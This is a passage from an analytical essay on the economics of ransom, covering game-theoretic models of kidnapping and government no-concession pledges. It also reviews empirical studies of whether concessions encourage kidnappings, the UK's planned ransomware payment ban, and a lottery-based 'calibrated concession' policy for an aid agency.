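Suppose *W* is $10 million, *a* is 25% and the police catch one kidnapper in five. The family will then pay any demand up to $2.5 million in full. If the kidnapper demanded $3 million, the family's best offer would be $1.75 million, leaving about a 10% chance that he kills the hostage. If he demanded more than about $4.2 million, the family would offer nothing. He therefore demands $2.5 million. Allowing for the chance that the police recover the money, he expects to keep $2 million, so he is deterred only if he would rather lose $10 million than be caught.

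Better policing raises the ransom a family will pay, because the family is more likely to get its money back. If the police catch two kidnappers in five, the family will pay up to $3.33 million. But the kidnapper still expects to keep only $2 million, and the risk of capture now deters him if being caught is as bad for him as losing $5 million.

Iqbal and colleagues let the chance of capture depend on whether the kidnapper killed or released the hostage. Extra effort to catch kidnappers who kill does not make families more willing to pay. But if releasing a hostage made capture more likely, perhaps because she could identify the kidnapper, a calm kidnapper might prefer to kill her.

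### Why governments break their pledges

The family in Selten's model cares only about its own hostage, but a government also has to consider the next kidnapping. In *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, Lapan and Sandler (1988) asked when a government would want to commit itself never to negotiate. Sandler and Arce (2003) summarise the model in *Terrorism & game theory*. The government first spends money on protection, which makes hostage-taking more likely to fail. Terrorists then attack if they expect to gain. When the government makes its pledge, it does not know how bad the consequences of refusing will be, because they depend on whom the terrorists capture.

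Suppose a government has pledged not to concede, and a concession would cost it the equivalent of $50 million. Refusing would cost it $20 million for each of 19 hostages out of 20, but $200 million for the twentieth, perhaps a minister's child. It then keeps its pledge in 19 cases and breaks it in one. If each attempt costs the terrorists $1 million and a concession is worth $30 million to them, they still attack, because a 5% chance of a concession is worth $1.5 million.

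The terrorists spend their $1 million before they make any demand, so the threshold in the general formula is their cost divided by what they would receive, or 1/30. The government concedes one time in 20, which is above that threshold. The government's exceptions are also predictable, which gives terrorists a reason to look for important hostages.

Governments with policies against concessions have sometimes been willing to make them. The United States traded arms for the release of three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974.

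According to Sandler and Arce, a pledge works only under four conditions:

- The terrorists believe it.
- The government knows in advance what refusing will cost.
- The terrorists gain nothing from taking hostages except through concessions.
- The government spends enough on protection to stop attempts from succeeding.

Sandler and Arce consider all four conditions doubtful in practice. They suggest that a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty might stop a government from going back on its word. An LDT government could keep its pledge without either, but this would help only with the first condition. Terrorists who wanted publicity or martyrdom might still attack a government that was certain to refuse.

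### Do concessions lead to more kidnappings?

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, looked for the effect of concessions in records of kidnappings from 1978 to 2013. They compared countries that differ in how often kidnappers obtain concessions. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, reports the rates:

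| Hostages' nationality | Cases with concessions, 1978–2000 | Cases with concessions, 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union except the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay, including France, Germany and Italy | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The last two groups overlap. Even the countries that reportedly pay ransoms gave kidnappers what they wanted in only about a quarter of cases, and kidnappers of Americans and Britons succeeded in about a tenth of cases.

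Brandt and colleagues modeled the number of kidnappings each month as a random count around an underlying rate. The rate can jump at dates suggested by the data and can also depend on how often earlier kidnappers succeeded. They estimate that kidnappers' successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period. They conclude that the United States and Britain avoided a large increase by refusing to concede.

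These figures may partly reflect other causes. For example, a terrorist group that grows stronger may win more concessions and also take more hostages. Jenkins points out that many kidnappings after 2001 took place in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to capture than Americans.

Jenkins, who had studied hostage policy at the RAND Corporation since the 1970s, relied on counts and case histories instead of a statistical model. A terrorism database at the University of Maryland lists 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. There were 78 in the 1970s, when the United States adopted its policy, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s, 48 in the 2000s, and 46 from 2010 to 2016. Jenkins sees no noticeable decline that he can attribute to the policy.

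Refusing also does not seem to have made Americans less likely to be kidnapped than people of other nationalities. The same database lists 149 cases involving Britons, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans. These counts do not adjust for how many people from each country were in dangerous places.

Jenkins finds somewhat stronger evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping. In September 1969, Brazil released 15 prisoners in exchange for the American ambassador. Kidnappers then seized the Japanese consul general, the German ambassador and finally the Swiss ambassador, for whom they demanded the release of 70 prisoners. But kidnappings also continued in Uruguay, where the government refused to concede. They had declined in both countries by the mid-1970s, after the authorities crushed the groups responsible. Jenkins considers capturing kidnappers and destroying their organisations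 the most powerful deterrent.

Refusing to pay appears to harm the hostages. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* reports that 81% of European Union hostages held by jihadist groups were freed, compared with 33% of Britons and 25% of Americans. It also reports that 14 of 15 Americans taken by ISIS or its close allies died, while 14 of 16 continental Europeans went free. Jenkins warns that the groups' particular hostility to the United States may explain part of the difference.

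### Why the studies seem to disagree

Brandt and colleagues estimate how many more kidnappings there would have been with more concessions. Jenkins looks for a visible fall in kidnappings or a difference between nationalities. A refusal could prevent some kidnappings without producing either.

One reason is that kidnappers often take whomever they can get. Suppose a gang seizes Westerners without knowing their nationality, and a quarter of them are Americans. Each kidnapping costs the gang $300,000, and it collects $1 million for each hostage except the Americans, who bring in nothing. Ransoms average $750,000 a hostage, so the gang keeps kidnapping. The American refusal makes kidnapping less profitable, but it protects Americans no more than anyone else. Likewise, each country's ransoms put everyone at risk.

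Kidnappers may also decide what to ask for long after the capture. The opinion article *Four Myths About Ransoms* notes that ISIS made no ransom demands for 17 hostages in Syria until it had held them for many months.

Secret payments distort the evidence further. A database records a hidden concession as a refusal, but the kidnappers know they were paid. If the payment encourages them to kidnap again, refusing looks less effective than it is. Kidnappers may also suspect a ransom when nobody paid one. When a group in Syria released the American journalist Peter Theo Curtis in 2014 after negotiations with Qatar, everyone involved denied that anyone had paid. Other terrorists had reason to suspect otherwise, since Qatar had reportedly arranged ransoms for Europeans.

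A government's refusal also matters less when somebody else will pay. Unknown perpetrators carried out 118 of the 356 kidnappings of Americans, and Jenkins thinks most were criminals who wanted cash and did not care who provided it. The US government discourages families and companies from paying ransoms but has not prosecuted them for it. In Argentina, where the government refused to concede, guerrillas turned to companies, and the guerrillas' demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions.

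Finally, the number of kidnappings is small. At an average of eight a year, Americans would suffer about 80 in a decade, and chance alone would often change that total by nine or more in either direction. A policy that prevented one kidnapping in ten would reduce the total by only about eight, which would be almost impossible to detect from the counts.

### Ransomware and the British ban

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts or steals a victim's data so the attacker can demand payment. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis estimates that victims' payments fell for the second year in a row in 2025, to about $820 million. Fewer than 30% of victims paid, the lowest rate on record, according to Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026). These figures do not show that refusals reduced the number of attacks.

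If 30% of victims pay, an attack is profitable whenever the ransom is more than about 3.3 times what the attack costs. An attacker who spends $20,000 to break into a company and demands $1 million profits on average if more than 2% of such victims pay, so calibrated concession here is almost the same as flat refusal.

The British government plans to ban some victims from paying ransoms. In January 2025 the Home Office proposed three measures: a payment ban for public bodies and operators of regulated critical infrastructure, a system for preventing payments by others, and compulsory reporting of attacks. It received 273 responses, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. Mondaq's *The UK's Ransomware Strategy* reports that 72% supported the ban and 60% thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered, but these opinions are not evidence that it would work.

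On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would go ahead with the ban. According to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware*, the ban will apply to hospitals, schools, councils, power stations and transport hubs, and medium and large companies will have to report attacks. The government intends to put the measures into its National Security Bill. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Plans Ransomware Payment Ban and Mandatory Reporting For Firms* points out that the government gave no timetable and did not explain how it would enforce the ban. The announcement also left out an earlier proposal that other businesses should notify the government before paying.

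Help Net Security, citing the BBC, reports that organisations breaking the ban will face sanctions, including fines. A fine works like the contract under which the shop owner forfeits $3,000 if she pays, so it has to be large enough to change the victim's decision. If a hospital would lose £10 million by refusing a demand for £1 million, it is still better off paying the ransom when the fine is below £9 million.

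The ban may also have little effect on attackers who do not choose their victims by country. At a workshop held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, in early 2025, some of the 38 participants doubted for this reason that the ban would significantly reduce attacks. They also noted that British victims are probably a single-digit percentage of the world total. If Britain accounted for 5% of payments and every British victim stopped paying, attackers would lose about $41 million of their $820 million.

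Attackers who do choose their victims may turn to companies that the ban does not cover. Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won't stop ransomware. Resilience might*, an opinion article published before the announcement, argues that the money would be better spent on making systems harder to attack. Italy and Colombia temporarily banned ransom payments for kidnapped people, and Jenkins sees little sign that the bans worked. He warns that such bans may just lead people to negotiate in secret.

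### Calibrated concession applied to a ransom

Suppose an aid agency sends staff to a region where gangs kidnap foreigners. A kidnapping costs a gang $300,000, including the risk of capture, and the gang demands $900,000. If the agency refuses, the gang kills the hostage, which is as bad for the agency as losing $10 million.

The agency can pay slightly less than a third of the time without making kidnapping profitable. It chooses 30%, which leaves a gang with an expected loss of $30,000. Over ten years, 20 gangs would kidnap its staff only if they expected to profit. A few others would do so anyway, because they misjudge the agency or don't know that their hostages work for it.

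| Agency's policy | A gang expects | Agency's loss if two gangs kidnap anyway | Agency's loss if four do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $600,000 | $19.8 million | $21.6 million |
| Pay 30% of the time | −$30,000 | $14.5 million | $29.1 million |
| Never pay | −$300,000 | $20 million | $40 million |

Calibrated concession costs least if two gangs kidnap anyway, while paying every time costs least if four do. But the table uses a fixed ransom of $900,000, and gangs would probably ask a reliable payer for more, as happened in Brazil. If the demand doubled and four gangs kidnapped anyway, always paying would cost $43.2 million, more than never paying.

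### What would stop an institution from using it

The agency would first have to show that it had left the decision to chance. It could publish a rule in advance that depends on a number nobody controls, such as paying if the last two digits of the next national lottery draw are below 30. A gang could then check the result for itself, unlike the boss who had to take an employee's word for the roll of a die.

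As with repeated offers in the ultimatum game, the agency has to refuse every later demand for the same hostage. If it drew again after refusing, the total chance of payment would rise to 51% and the gang would expect a profit of $159,000.

The agency would also have to defend a refusal to the hostage's family. An agency that never pays can appeal to a principle, and one that always pays can point to the people it has saved, but one that draws lots has to explain why it paid for one employee and let another die because of two random digits. It could reply that everyone had the same chance, which is fairer than the exceptions governments make for important hostages. But the dead hostage's family would know what the agency had done, and the people whom the policy saved from being kidnapped would never know that it had helped them.

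If a government drew lots, the pressure that leads governments to break pledges not to pay would arise in seven cases out of ten. Jenkins observes that a government facing a hostage crisis must avoid looking either callous or cowardly. Drawing lots could make it look callous when it refuses and cowardly when it pays.

Haggling might avoid some of these difficulties. Suppose the chance that a gang releases the hostage equals the share of its demand that the agency offers, as in Selten's model when *a* is close to 1. If the agency always offers $500,000 against a demand of $900,000, the hostage has a 56% chance of surviving instead of 30%, and the agency never has to draw lots. The gang collects about $278,000 on average, less than the kidnapping costs it, so the policy still deters kidnapping. The agency does need to know how gangs react to low offers, and a family might still blame it for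 offering too little.

Professional negotiators already try to keep ransoms down. According to *The Price of a Life*, a book chapter on kidnap insurance, kidnappers release hostages only when they think they have extracted as much as they can. The negotiators therefore try to convince them that the money has run out. The chapter warns that very large ransoms can set off a cycle of more kidnappings and higher demands.

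Whether it haggles or draws lots, the agency needs to estimate the gang's costs. If a kidnapping actually costs $200,000, not $300,000, the threshold is 22%, and paying 30% of the time gives the gang an expected profit of $70,000. For terrorists, publicity can offset the cost. If publicity is worth $200,000 to a group whose costs are $300,000, the threshold falls to 11%. If it is worth $300,000 or more, even a policy of never paying will not deter the group.

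Other payers cause a similar problem. Suppose that when the agency refuses, the hostage's family or an insurer pays the same ransom one time in five. To keep the total chance of payment below a third, the agency must pay less than one time in six. If others would pay more than a third of the time, kidnapping is profitable even when the agency never pays. The agency could ask its staff and their families to agree in advance not to pay, but it could hardly enforce this agreement when someone's life was at stake.

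### A published record instead of a visible draw

The agency could instead publish its past decisions, as Samin suggested, and let kidnappers estimate how likely it is to concede. It would then not have to prove that any single decision was random. Sandler and Arce describe a 1983 model in which terrorists similarly use a government's past concessions to judge how much it is likely to concede.

Kidnappings are too rare for anyone to infer a precise policy from the agency's record. If the agency pays 30% of the time, a record of 20 cases will usually contain between three and nine payments, so the observed rate could be anywhere from 15% to 45%. To show that the rate is below a third, with a margin of error of about three percentage points, the agency would need around 750 cases, which would take more than 90 years at eight kidnappings a year. It could choose a lower rate, such as 15%, to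 leave more room for misunderstanding, but it would then lose more hostages.

A record also has to be complete, because a kidnapper who suspects secret payments will not trust it. An independent auditor could check the agency's accounts, but not those of families and insurers. If the record showed that the agency usually paid ransoms for doctors but not for drivers, gangs would look for doctors to kidnap. The agency would have to show that its decisions followed no such pattern, which is easier if it really draws lots.

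Ransomware provides many more cases. More than 300 British businesses voluntarily reported attacks in the past year, according to the Cabinet Office, and compulsory reporting should add to that number. If the reports included payments, the government could publish how often victims paid without naming them. At 300 cases a year, it would have 750 in two and a half years. But each company would decide separately, and one company's refusal hardly changes the overall rate, so each would still have a reason to pay and leave the others to deter the next attack.
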